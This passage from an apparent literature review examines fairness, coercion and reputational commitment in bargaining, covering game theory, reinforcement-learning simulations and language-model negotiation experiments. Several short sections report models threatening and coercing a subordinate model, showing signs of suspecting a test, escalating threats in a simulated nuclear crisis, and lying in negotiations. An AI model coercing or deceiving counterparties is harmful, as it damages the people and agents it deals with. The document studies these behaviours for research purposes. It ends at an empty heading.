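Fairness failed under three combinations of learning settings. Learners with a low learning rate and little weight on the future settled on 3, since a responder had no reason to sacrifice anything. Learners with a high learning rate and a heavy weight on the future never stabilized, because each new result overwrote too much of what they had learned. Learners with a high learning rate and little weight on the future accepted anything as responders and made nearly random offers as proposers.

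Others have since extended the result to a two-dimensional grid, where learners adjust their offers and thresholds up or down instead of choosing from three levels. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that this version also produces more fairness when learners value experience and future rewards. They caution that behavioural experiments have done little to validate reinforcement learning as an account of human behaviour, but this matters less for the question of what trained programs do.

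Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave the learners a second reward whenever both players earned the same. Without this reward, about 85 percent of offers and thresholds were fair. As its weight grew, proposers came to offer 5 almost always. At moderate weights, though, most responders lowered their threshold to 3, because a higher threshold no longer mattered once proposers had stopped making low offers. Such a responder would accept 3 from a newcomer who did not care about equality, at least until it learned to refuse. Training that makes proposers fair can therefore make responders more willing to accept low offers from other proposers.

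In all these Q-learning studies, an agent remembers only the last round with the same partner, cannot choose its partner, and cannot commit to future actions. A responder that refuses in one round may accept in a later one if refusing has not worked. The studies give good evidence that agents can learn to hold out against unfair offers when they meet repeatedly, but they do not test whether outsiders would shun a harsh proposer. There is also little work of this kind. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) describes the repeated ultimatum game as relatively unexplored compared with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

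### What language models offer and accept

Language models have learned tendencies before they play the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 and, separately, to state the smallest share they would accept. They varied whether each side was a person or an AI and ran each combination 50 times, clearing the model's context each time.

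| Model | Average offer | Average smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

A demand for 8 out of 10 leaves the other side 20 percent, which is more than the average minimum share that four of the six models would accept. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. The smallest Llama model usually insisted on half, but lowered its minimum sharply when it played for itself against another AI. The averages hide much of this variation. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than 90 percent when acting for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 percent when advising a person.

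Offers above half seem strange for a player who wants money, but the models often described refusal as the main danger when explaining their choices. Mistral once advised a proposer to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to be sure of a deal. Araujo and Uhlig think this may result from training models to be helpful and agreeable. A proposer that gives up this much to avoid refusal should be easy to exploit for a responder that has visibly committed to refusing low offers, but no responder in the experiment could make such a commitment.

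Researchers compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, to find out whether a proposer takes the risk of refusal into account. A proposer who does should offer more in the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on ten models, with 150 queries for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. They used the instructions from an earlier experiment in India, where the experimenters told proposers that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. People given those instructions offered 19 percent of the stake on average, far below the usual 40.

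| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Only five of the ten models offered more when the other side could refuse, and the other five offered less. The size of a model's offer is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. DeepSeek-R1 offered very little, but its written reasoning weighed how low it could go without being turned down, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was generous in both games. DeepSeek-R1 might be the better target for a coercive responder, since a threat to refuse can raise an offer only if the proposer takes refusals into account, but this is a guess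 from one-off offers. Polachek and colleagues tested models only as proposers, so there are no rejection rates to compare with these offers.

In studies that measured rejection rates, the rates changed with the framing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models rejected more offers when steered towards sadness or disgust, as people do in such experiments, and suggests that the models may have learned this from texts about the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig found little sign of copied answers in their models' explanations, but a model can absorb an experiment's results without citing it. Whatever the source of the behaviour, a refusal that depends on mood is less reliable than a commitment to refuse.

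The models in these two offer experiments had no record of past play, never met the same partner twice and could not choose their partners. The experiments show how readily some models yielded to a harsh opening offer. They do not test what the same models would do if they learned that a proposer had demanded 8 from everyone else, or that it could no longer change its demand. The models are also older or smaller, and well behind the strongest available in late 2026.

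### Holding out for more than half

The evidence on greedy firmness is scattered across studies that were mostly about fairness. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, responders could insist on 8 but soon stopped doing so. Both players choose almost at random at the start. Against random offers of 3, 5 and 8, a responder who accepts anything averages 5.33, one who insists on at least 5 averages 4.33, and one who insists on 8 averages only 2.67. Learners therefore drop the demand for 8 first, before proposers have had time to learn to meet it.

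A committed responder would keep its high threshold, and under the same learning rule the proposer would then learn to give in, as the target of any inflexible demand does. The disappearance of the high threshold shows that uncommitted learners give up greedy demands early. It is not evidence that such demands fail once an agent has bound itself to them, which is the case the theory of coercive commitment addresses.

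Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to make offers and another to accept or reject them, in negotiations over several issues with a deadline. Against opponents whose demands fell on a fixed schedule, the networks learned to exploit the schedule. Against some opponents that answered concession with concession, they learned to use non-credible threats, which a player would do better not to carry out, such as refusing the last acceptable offer. These threats forced fairer results. Chang compares this use of threats to the reputation-based strategies of the evolutionary models.

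The same training method produced exploitation or fairness depending on how the opponent responded to pressure. Chang's agents had no public record, could not choose whom to bargain with, and were not bound to carry out their threats. Their threats worked because the networks had learned a habit of refusing.

Responders' demands also depend on how much they lose by refusing. In the model by Ichinose and Sayama, players' offers and thresholds vary randomly around inherited values, and after a refusal the same pair may try again. When the chance of another try was below about 70 percent, the random variation pushed offers up, but thresholds stayed low. At 80 percent and above, thresholds rose as well, since a responder could wait for a better offer. Near 100 percent, with enough variation, players became what the researchers call naysayers, who demanded more as responders than they would offer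 as proposers, because refusing lost them almost nothing. The model included neither coercive threats nor reputations.

Greed also spread when artificial agents rewarded it. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) simulated 100 people who copied more successful people, and added artificial agents that accounted for a tenth of each person's meetings. The agents were meant to encourage fairness. They accepted higher offers more readily, and they offered each person the smallest amount they judged that person would accept, so anyone who raised the minimum they would accept got more from them.

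Depending on where the population started, it ended in one of three states. In the first, people converged on the fairer split that the artificial agents encouraged, though this required the agents to distinguish sharply between good and bad offers. In the second, people went back to offering and accepting almost nothing. In the third, they raised their thresholds as far as they could, refused every offer from each other, and earned only from deals with the artificial agents, so nine meetings in ten ended without a deal. The third state disappeared when the researchers changed the offer that the artificial agents accepted about half the time from a quarter of the pie to half.

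Cimpeanu and Stewart's artificial agents offer whatever they believe the responder will insist on, a type of proposer that Nowak and colleagues left out. The simulated people could not choose their partners, and their acceptance thresholds were habits they could copy and drop. Even so, meeting accommodating partners a tenth of the time was enough to make extreme demands worth keeping, although those demands lost them every deal with everyone else.

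## When being able to leave defeats an inflexible demand

Economists have worked out when a sensible bargainer would give in to extreme demands like those in Cimpeanu and Stewart's simulation, and how the answer changes if that bargainer can walk away. Their theory centres on commitment types, who always demand a fixed share and never accept less. Such players may be rare, but an ordinary player can gain by imitating one. A player's reputation here is the probability that others assign to the player being a commitment type. It can rise within a single negotiation, even between players with no record of each other.

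### Why toughness pays between two bargainers

The benchmark is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two ordinary players take turns proposing a split and lose a little from every delay. If offers follow each other quickly, the players agree at once, and the more patient one gets the larger share. Equally patient players split a pie of 10 evenly.

The economist Roger Myerson showed in a 1991 textbook how a small doubt upsets this result. Suppose one player has a 1 percent chance of being a commitment type who demands 8, and the other is known to be ordinary. According to Fanning and Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), the first player then gets close to 8 if both are patient, even if the first player loses more by waiting.

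The ordinary player could try to outwait the demander, but she would soon have no reason to continue. She gets 2 whenever she gives in, so she should hold out only if the demander is likely to soften soon. Suppose she waits through each stretch of time only if there is at least an even chance that the demander will soften during it. The probability that the demander insists through seven stretches is then at most 1/2⁷, or 0.8 percent. But she initially saw a 1 percent chance of facing a commitment type, who always insists, so she can't consistently expect to hold out that long. In Myerson's argument, the stretches shrink as the last possible moment for giving in approaches. With frequent offers, even a short delay contains too many stretches, so she gives in almost immediately.

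In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) gave both players some chance of being a commitment type. A player who changes its demand after the opening demands reveals that it is ordinary. It is then in the position of Myerson's ordinary player and gets little more than it would by accepting the other side's demand. So each player in effect chooses only when to accept that demand, and the negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in.

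The speed at which players give in follows from a simple balance. Suppose both demand a share α, which is more than half, and a payoff loses a fraction r of its value per round of delay. A player who gives in gets 1 − α, so waiting one more round loses r(1 − α). If the other side gives in with probability λ per round, waiting also brings a chance λ of getting α instead of 1 − α, which is a gain of 2α − 1. In equilibrium, the two balance:

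r(1 − α) = λ(2α − 1), so λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

Players who demand 60 percent give in at a rate of 2r, and players who demand 80 percent at a rate of only r/3. If r is 1 percent per round, these rates are 2 percent and a third of a percent per round. Greedier demands lead to longer standoffs because a player loses less by delaying a poor deal and gains more if the other side gives in.

Only ordinary players give in, so each round of deadlock makes it likelier that both players are commitment types. Both reputations grow at rate λ, and both must reach certainty at the same moment. If one player's reputation got there first, the other player, if ordinary, would give in at once, and the first player would have stopped giving in shortly beforehand to wait for that. Players who start with different reputations can finish together only if the weaker one sometimes gives in at the very start. Let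 z_i be the stronger player's initial reputation and z_j the weaker player's. If the weaker player gives in immediately with probability p and the other side sees that this has not happened, Bayes' rule raises the weaker player's reputation to z_j/(1 − p). Setting this equal to z_i gives

p = 1 − z_j/z_i.

Suppose the players each demand 8 out of 10 and start with reputations of 10 and 4 percent. The weaker player gives in immediately 60 percent of the time, so an ordinary stronger player averages 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6, and an ordinary weaker player averages 2. If neither gives in immediately, the standoff can last about 690 rounds at r = 1 percent, compared with 115 if both had demanded 6. If the players start with equal reputations, neither gives in immediately and each ordinary player averages only 2, so most of the pie is lost to delay and deadlock. This resembles a commitment race in which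 both agents have bound themselves to 8, except that here each can still back down.

### Why modest demands do well

A greedy demand also puts a player at a disadvantage against an opponent who demands less. If player i demands α_i and player j demands α_j, player j gives in at a rate of r(1 − α_j)/(α_i + α_j − 1). A player who demands 6 against an opponent who demands 8 therefore gives in at rate r, and the opponent gives in at r/2. Because the modest player gives in more readily, each round in which they hold out is better evidence that they are committed, so their reputation grows twice as fast. If both start with a 10 percent reputation for commitment, the player demanding 8 has to give in immediately with probability 0.68. If both start at 1 percent, the probability is 0.9.

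This advantage becomes decisive as commitment types become rarer. Abreu and Gul found that if players can choose among many demands to imitate, each ends up with about what Rubinstein's model predicts, which is 5 for equally patient players. A player can secure that share with a defensive commitment, insisting on 5 however much the other side demands.

The result holds only if the other side's commitment is in doubt. When an agent can prove that it is bound, for example by publishing code that it cannot change, the probability of commitment is 1, and a counterpart with no outside option gives in immediately. Learned agents may also lack the consistent beliefs that these equilibria assume. Fanning and Wolitzky report a result by Wolitzky that assumes only that the opponent behaves sensibly given some belief. In that result, a player with a 1 percent chance of being committed can still secure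 about 18 percent of the pie by announcing a demand that rises to make up for delay.

Commitment types might survive among learned agents without anyone designing them. In an evolutionary model that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, sophisticated behaviour slightly lowers ordinary players' payoffs, so some inflexible players remain in the population. For every type that demands a share α, there is another that demands 1 − α. A population can settle with one type demanding 8 and another 2, much like the unequal custom in Valković's example.

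### When both sides can leave

In all these models, a player who doesn't give in can only keep waiting. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) adds the option of leaving. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 10, and each may be a commitment type who demands 8. Either can end the talks at any time, after which each receives 3. Leaving is worse than an even split but better than giving in, which yields 2.

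When both players are known to be ordinary, an outside option of 3 would make no difference, because each expects about 5 from the talks and neither would believe a threat to leave. But it removes the reason to imitate a commitment type. An ordinary player who becomes convinced that the other is committed will leave and take 3, so ordinary players never give in to a demand for 8, and an imitator gains nothing by holding out. Anyone who does make the demand is therefore probably a real commitment type, and the other side leaves at once.

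Pei (2023) states the theorem in full in the lecture slides *Reputational Bargaining II*. An ordinary player who moves first proposes the Rubinstein split, and an ordinary opponent accepts immediately. If the first player asks for more than that but less than the committed demand, the opponent refuses and proposes the Rubinstein split. If the first player makes the committed demand, the opponent leaves. Compte and Jehiel reached a similar conclusion for outside options that become available only later.

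This model clearly penalizes coercion. Against an ordinary counterpart, an agent bound to demand 8 gets 3 and a flexible agent gets 5, so the commitment lowers the agent's payoff by 2 per meeting. The target loses nothing by refusing, because it prefers leaving to the deal on offer. This removes the main obstacle to punishing a coercer, without requiring any record of past conduct.

The result depends on both sides having a good alternative. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, worked out what happens if only one side has one. The table shows the three cases when both commitment types demand 8 and offers are frequent.

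| A's value of leaving | B's value of leaving | What ordinary players do | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both wait for the other to give in | 2 and 2 if equally reputable |
| 3 | 1 | A insists on 8 and B soon gives in | About 8 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Both settle for an even split | 5 and 5 |

In the middle row, B gains nothing by insisting on 8, because A would rather leave than accept 2. B therefore soon reveals that it is ordinary. A can keep insisting on 8, because B has no better choice than to accept 2. Being able to leave protects a player from coercion and can also let that player coerce the other successfully.

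The demand also has to be harsh, since a coercer can ask for slightly less than would make its target leave. Discussing Compte and Jehiel's model, Fanning and Wolitzky note that players who can choose among many demands to imitate tend to choose moderate ones, and that giving in to a moderate demand may be better than leaving. The model is therefore most informative about markets with a few, quite aggressive commitment types.

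In a richer model by Fanning, there is still a limit on what a tough seller can get. The buyer privately knows how much the good is worth to her and what she could get elsewhere, and both sides can pretend to be committed to any of many fixed prices. As truly committed bargainers become rare, the seller picks a price below half the lowest value a buyer might have or the lowest outside option, whichever is higher, and the buyer either accepts immediately or leaves. If the lowest value is 10 and the lowest outside option is 3, the price stays below 5.

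Experiments with people give the theory partial support. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an experiment in which some participants unknowingly faced a computer that always made the same demand. Participants made that demand more often than a control group did, although many still asked for an equal split. When other researchers added outside options to the design, participants imitated aggressive demands less, as Compte and Jehiel predicted. But they left too often, so their combined earnings did not improve.

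*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) models players who can end talks by forcing a court ruling rather than by leaving. A commitment type goes to court whenever it gets the chance and wins against an ordinary opponent, while ordinary players can only bluff. A bargainer who could have gone to court by now but has not therefore looks less likely to be committed. When commitment types are rare, the option never helps the player who has it and can lower that player's payoff.

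### When the alternative is another bargainer

Compte and Jehiel take the value of leaving as given. For most learned agents, that value would come from finding another partner, who might also make an inflexible demand. In Atakan and Ekmekci's model, members of two groups, such as workers and firms, enter a market at a steady rate and are paired at random to bargain. An agent can leave a partner to wait for another, or leave the market for a very small payoff. A small fraction of entrants on each side are commitment types.

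A player who can always meet someone new may still accept 2, because the flow of people through the market limits how much a new search is worth. Suppose 100 workers and 100 firms enter every month, and 10 of the workers and 5 of the firms are commitment types who demand 8. If ordinary players refused every committed partner, they could only deal with each other. Since 90 ordinary workers and 95 ordinary firms arrive each month, at least 5 ordinary firms would fail to find a deal. These firms would accumulate in the market, so a firm that left a partner would face a longer and longer search for the next one. Eventually the search would be worth no more than the 2 that a committed worker offers.

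It is also impossible for one side to refuse while the other gives in. If ordinary firms accepted the demands of committed workers but ordinary workers rejected committed firms, all 100 workers would find deals each month, but there would be only 95 ordinary firms to make them. Atakan and Ekmekci proved that, in any steady state with equal inflows, going back to the market is worth no more to either side than giving in to a commitment type. The proof requires the share of commitment types to differ between the two sides, but the difference can be tiny.

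Commitment types always find someone who will accept their terms, which keeps imitation worthwhile. Searching is worth at most about 2 out of 10 to each side, although two ordinary players could split the pie evenly. This loss depends on how much commitment types demand, not on how many there are, so it persists even if only one entrant in a thousand is inflexible. Fanning and Wolitzky explain why players do not give in immediately, although they often would without a market. If firms often gave in at the first meeting, a worker facing a stubborn firm would do better to leave and try the next one, and firms would lose their reason to hold out. Instead, players hold out and sometimes break off talks. In the published version of the paper, Atakan and Ekmekci (2014) conclude that access to the market worsens the inefficiency that inflexible types cause. Fanning and Wolitzky add that a wider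 choice of commitment types might reduce it, though this is unclear.

Unequal numbers let the scarcer side coerce the other. Suppose 150 workers and 100 firms enter each month, with few commitment types on either side. Every month some workers must leave without a job, and they leave only if staying is worth almost nothing to them. Workers therefore accept any firm's committed demand. A firm can replace a worker quickly, so it never accepts a worker's demand for 8. Every ordinary firm imitates a commitment type and gets close to 8 almost immediately. If there are several kinds of commitment type, firms imitate the greediest.

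The shortage of firms alone would not have produced this outcome. Without commitment types, each matched pair in this market would still split the pie evenly, because making a counteroffer is faster than finding a new partner. The market with unequal numbers of firms and workers is also more efficient, since the two sides agree quickly. A researcher who counted only the deals agents reached would conclude that coercion helped.

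Players in this model see no record of earlier matches, so a firm cannot at first tell a worker who has insisted on 8 a hundred times from a newcomer. Each player judges a new partner by the proportion of commitment types in the market and by what happens in the current negotiation. Adding a record could weaken or strengthen coercers. If agents could search for partners with a history of even splits, leaving would become more valuable, and a coercer could lose deals. But if they still met at random, a long history of insisting on 8 would make the demand more believable, and firms would give in sooner.

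### A buyer with two sellers

Özyurt (2015), in *Searching for a Bargain*, studied a smaller market where the target is a buyer facing two sellers. The good is worth 10 to her and nothing to them. The sellers post prices. The buyer can accept one of these prices, or she can make a lower offer, visit one of the sellers and wait for him to accept it. She can switch sellers at a very small cost. Each of the three players might be a commitment type.

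Suppose one seller posts 8, another posts 6, and the buyer offers 1. The buyer visits the more expensive seller first. She will not pay 8 because she can buy from the other seller at 6, and an ordinary seller knows that she will leave unless he gives in. If he proposed a price in between, he would reveal that he is ordinary and do no better than if he accepted her offer. So he sells at 1. The cheaper seller gets the sale only if his rival is truly inflexible.

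In this market, looking committed hurts a seller who has a competitor. When a seller undercuts his rival, the buyer concludes that he is a commitment type and prefers to bargain with the rival, who might still give way. In a negotiation between two players, by contrast, an ordinary opponent gives in to a player she believes is committed.

However, this kind of competition does not guarantee low prices. Sellers have no reason to undercut each other, because a lower price does not attract the buyer. If both sellers post 8 and the buyer has a weak reputation for toughness, she cannot credibly threaten to leave until she looks more committed. That can happen only if an ordinary buyer sometimes pays the 8 before leaving, which gives the sellers a profit. Any price from zero to the full value of the good can occur in equilibrium, even when commitment types are very rare and switching is almost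 free. This is also true with more than two sellers.

In the main version of the model, both sellers observe the buyer's moves, so being tough in one shop helps her in the next. When Özyurt instead assumed that sellers could not see which shops she had visited or for how long, their market power increased. Information about targets can therefore restrain sellers, provided it shows that the target is hard to exploit.

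### One reputation, two opponents

*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models one player, the centre, who bargains with two others at the same time while everyone sees who gives in to whom. Each dispute is a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's, in which the winner gets a fixed share. The centre is either committed in both disputes or ordinary in both. As soon as she gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she is ordinary, so she must give in to both.

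Schelling's union gained bargaining strength from such a link between its negotiations. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, however, the link never helps the centre and can hurt her, compared with two separate negotiations that outsiders cannot see.

| Initial reputations | Effect of the public link on the centre | Effect on her opponents |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent is more reputable than both other players | None | None |
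| One opponent is the most reputable, and the centre is no more reputable than the other | None overall | The stronger one loses and the weaker one gains |
| One opponent is the most reputable, and the centre comes next | She loses | The stronger one loses and the weaker one never loses |

In an example where the centre loses, each dispute is over a pie of 10 and the winner gets 8. The strong opponent has a reputation of 8 percent, the centre 2 percent and the weak opponent 1 percent. In separate negotiations, the weak opponent would give in immediately half the time, so the centre would average 5 against the weak opponent and 2 against the strong one, for a total of 7.

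When the negotiations are public, the strong opponent begins by waiting. If the centre gives in, she settles both disputes on bad terms, so delay hurts her twice as much as it would in the dispute with the weak opponent alone. To keep her willing to hold out, the weak opponent must give in twice as fast as he otherwise would, so his reputation grows twice as fast as hers. Both reputations must reach the strong opponent's at the same moment, and hers would get there late unless she sometimes gave in at the start. She does so with probability 1 − 2/√8, or about 29 percent. She now averages 4 in total instead of 7, and the weak opponent averages 3.8 instead of 2. The effect persists as commitment types become rarer, provided that the ratios between the reputations stay the same.

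The centre does worse if outsiders see only that a dispute ended in agreement, and not who gave in, because every agreement then lowers their estimate of the chance that she is committed. Even when all three players start with equal reputations, she then sometimes has to give in immediately. A record that lists completed deals without their terms could similarly weaken an agent that is bluffing.

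These results do not measure the penalty on coercion, because they compare ordinary players under public and private negotiation, and a player who really is committed never gives in to anyone. The opponents also cannot leave, only wait or give in, so the centre loses because of what they infer about her, not because anyone avoids her.

A tough player can gain when opponents come one after another. In *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013), a long-lived player bargains with a series of short-lived ones, and taking an outside option reveals some of the long-lived player's private information. He repeatedly takes costly outside options to build his reputation, until later opponents, who learn of his earlier refusals from the record, give in.

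### Partner choice in simulated populations

Simulations of evolving populations are more encouraging than these models, partly because they make different assumptions about partners. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation*, simulated the dictator game, where recipients normally cannot refuse. Fifty players met in random pairs, and an observer labelled each dictator good or bad using one of 256 possible rules. Successful strategies spread by imitation. With labels alone, dictators made fair divisions less than 34 percent of the time under every rule.

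Fairness rose when recipients could quit. When recipients quit half of their games with dictators labelled bad, 16 of the 256 rules produced fair divisions more than 55 percent of the time. In another version, dictators labelled good could quit when the recipient was labelled bad, and 10 rules reached that level. Under four of those ten rules, almost everyone was labelled bad and players mostly shared equally with recipients labelled bad, so a label can support fair behaviour without marking the people who behave fairly.

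When a recipient quit, both players got nothing, but the recipient had much less to lose than a target who refuses a demand for 8. The unfair dictators in the simulation offered only about 1 percent of the money, so a recipient who left gave up almost nothing and the dictator lost nearly everything. A target who refuses a demand for 8 and has no alternative gives up 20 percent of the money. Zhang and colleagues also fixed how often recipients quit and let only the strategies for dividing the money evolve, so the simulation does not test whether the willingness to refuse would survive.

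In simulations by Debove and colleagues, both offers and the willingness to refuse them evolved. When search was quick, equally productive partners ended up splitting their output evenly. When one partner produced twice as much as the other, it received 66 percent of the joint output, in proportion to its contribution.

Each side's alternatives explain this figure. Suppose a strong producer makes 2 units and a weak one makes 1. Two strong producers together make 4 and can take 2 each, so a strong producer has no reason to accept less than 2 from a weak one. Two weak producers can take 1 each, so a weak one will not accept less than 1. A mixed pair makes 3, exactly enough to cover both amounts. Partner choice therefore leaves no room for bargaining, and a producer who insists on more loses its partner. Debove and colleagues found the same proportions when they replaced the inherited offers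 with small neural networks that had to respond to a continuous range of productivities.

This outcome requires two generous assumptions, that what individuals know about a potential partner's offer is always accurate and that partners are always available. In Debove and colleagues' mathematical version of the model, turning down a partner does not reduce the number of partnerships an individual eventually has. The simulations relax the second assumption by making search take time, but everyone still looks for partners in the same pool, and chance decides which member of each pair sets the split, so neither role is in short supply. The firms in Atakan and Ekmekci's market, by contrast, can hold out for 8 because there are fewer of them than workers.

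## What negotiation experiments with language models show

The bargainers in these theories and simulations choose a demand, then hold it or drop it. Language models bargain in sentences, usually over several turns and sometimes over several issues, so a hard bargainer can also argue, bluff and warn. Most experiments pair two models for a single negotiation and compare what each gains. One newer experiment puts the same five agents through twenty negotiations, instructs some of them to bargain hard, and has the agents rate their trust in each other.

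### What hard bargaining earns in one meeting

NegotiationArena, a test environment from 2024, lets two language models bargain in plain text. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran its games with six models available in late 2025. In one game, a seller whose item cost 40 bargains with a buyer who values it at 60, so they have 20 units to divide. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

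The gap was wider in a multi-round ultimatum game. As proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 out of 100 against GPT-4.1 mini, which therefore received less than the 20% that a demand for 8 out of 10 would have left it. Gemini had made no commitment and had not been instructed to be tough. The result is consistent with the low minimum shares that several models set in one-shot ultimatum games.

A high opening price may do much to raise the final price. In 100 games where a model played against itself, Ríos and colleagues found a rank correlation between the first price proposed and the final price of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means the two always rise together. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found much the same in a car sale with ten terms to settle, from price and delivery date to color. The final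 price followed the first proposal far more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. Neither team assigned opening prices at random, though, so the result could instead come from sellers that open high also conceding slowly.

Cosentino and colleagues also used the car sale to test whether knowing the other side's priorities helps a negotiator. They used Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on both sides and ran 100 negotiations per condition. They scored each outcome from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the best possible deal. When only the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The failure rate rose from 13 to 22 percent. The models' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and correctly. Sellers mostly used this knowledge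 to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for anything in return.

Toughness also helped in a large competition between negotiating agents, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Dominant agents, meaning assertive and competitive ones, earned more points when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that, in the same research, agents seen as warm reached agreement more often. An agent can be both warm and dominant, so these findings don't imply that it must choose between a larger share and more deals.

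GPT-5 bargained well and still closed most of its deals in a benchmark built from business-school cases. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) screened 326 models down to 13 and paired them in negotiations of up to six rounds. If talks failed, each side received its best alternative. GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue, and it closed 96.1 percent of its negotiations across all the cases. Only Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher rate, at 96.5 percent, and the lowest was 78.9 percent. GPT-5 also took 60.3 percent of the gains in 68 price negotiations with business-school students. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students who had just received coaching took 53.8 percent against GPT-5, a lead too small to be statistically significant.

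*PieArena* also scored the transcripts for the reputation each negotiator would earn from its conduct. The side with the better reputation took a smaller share of the gains. A one-point advantage in reputation went with a share 22.79 percentage points smaller, but the models' average scores ranged only from the mid 0.5s to about 0.65. A more realistic advantage of a tenth of a point corresponds to a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. By contrast, a one-point difference in the rate of lying went with a share only 3.23 percentage points larger for the side that lied more.

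These figures allow a rough estimate of how much avoidance it would take to make hard bargaining unprofitable. Suppose two negotiators would otherwise split the gains evenly, and one of them takes 52.3 percent but ends up with a reputation a tenth of a point lower. If a lost deal brings nothing, that negotiator still gains unless its reputation loses it more than about one deal in 23. In a market where partners read the scores, they might well avoid it that often. However, nobody in *PieArena* could choose a partner based on these scores. The association may also run the other way, because a negotiator who settles for less may simply look more gracious. And GPT-5 had one of the two highest average reputations among the models, so strong bargaining does not always lead to a poor reputation.

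### When one side makes a threat

A negotiator that pushes for a better price, unlike one that makes threats, leaves the other side free to walk away unharmed. Fewer experiments test threats, and their results are less favourable to the side making them. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent used coercion on another while negotiating a meeting time, and failed talks largely cancelled out the coercive agent's gains.

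Threats between models were less effective in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. When both sides were credible, the conflict sped up.

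The last finding is the most relevant to reputation. Each model remembered how its opponent had behaved, and gave special weight to occasions when the opponent had gone much further than it had signalled. Schelling thought a threatener needed this kind of credibility, a reputation for following through. In Payne's games, credible opponents did not back down from each other, much like two agents that have each bound themselves to 8. But the games are an extreme case, because neither side could leave and one side always won. A model told to act as a nuclear power's leader may also be imitating harsh leaders described in its training data.

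How readily models threaten also depends on their training and their position. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Compassion in Machine Learning, 2026) put a model in charge of another that refused to do a task. None of Anthropic's models made threats, while every model from another developer did. Those other models coerced heavily when told they were the manager and less when told they were a peer. They were also more likely to suspect a test when they were managers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The subordinates could not switch to another manager, and the manager's conduct did not affect whom it could manage next.

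Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study the target of a threat in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that threats are directed at something harmless. In their example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob can instruct his agent to treat the rival burning $100 as equally bad. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat.

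In one experiment, researchers tested four ways of giving models a surrogate goal on 101 threat scenarios. Only telling the model about the goal worked much less well than training it further on examples or using a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model detected a threat against the surrogate goal, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translated version without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects.

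Surrogate goals reduce the damage from threats without making threats less profitable. In the earlier example, a target that refuses the threatener's demand for 8 loses 6 units. With a surrogate goal, the threatener would instead burn 1 unit of its own, and the target would lose only the 2 it had turned down. The target gives in as often as before because it treats the two kinds of threat alike, so the threatener's expected gain does not change.

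### Binding contracts between unequal players

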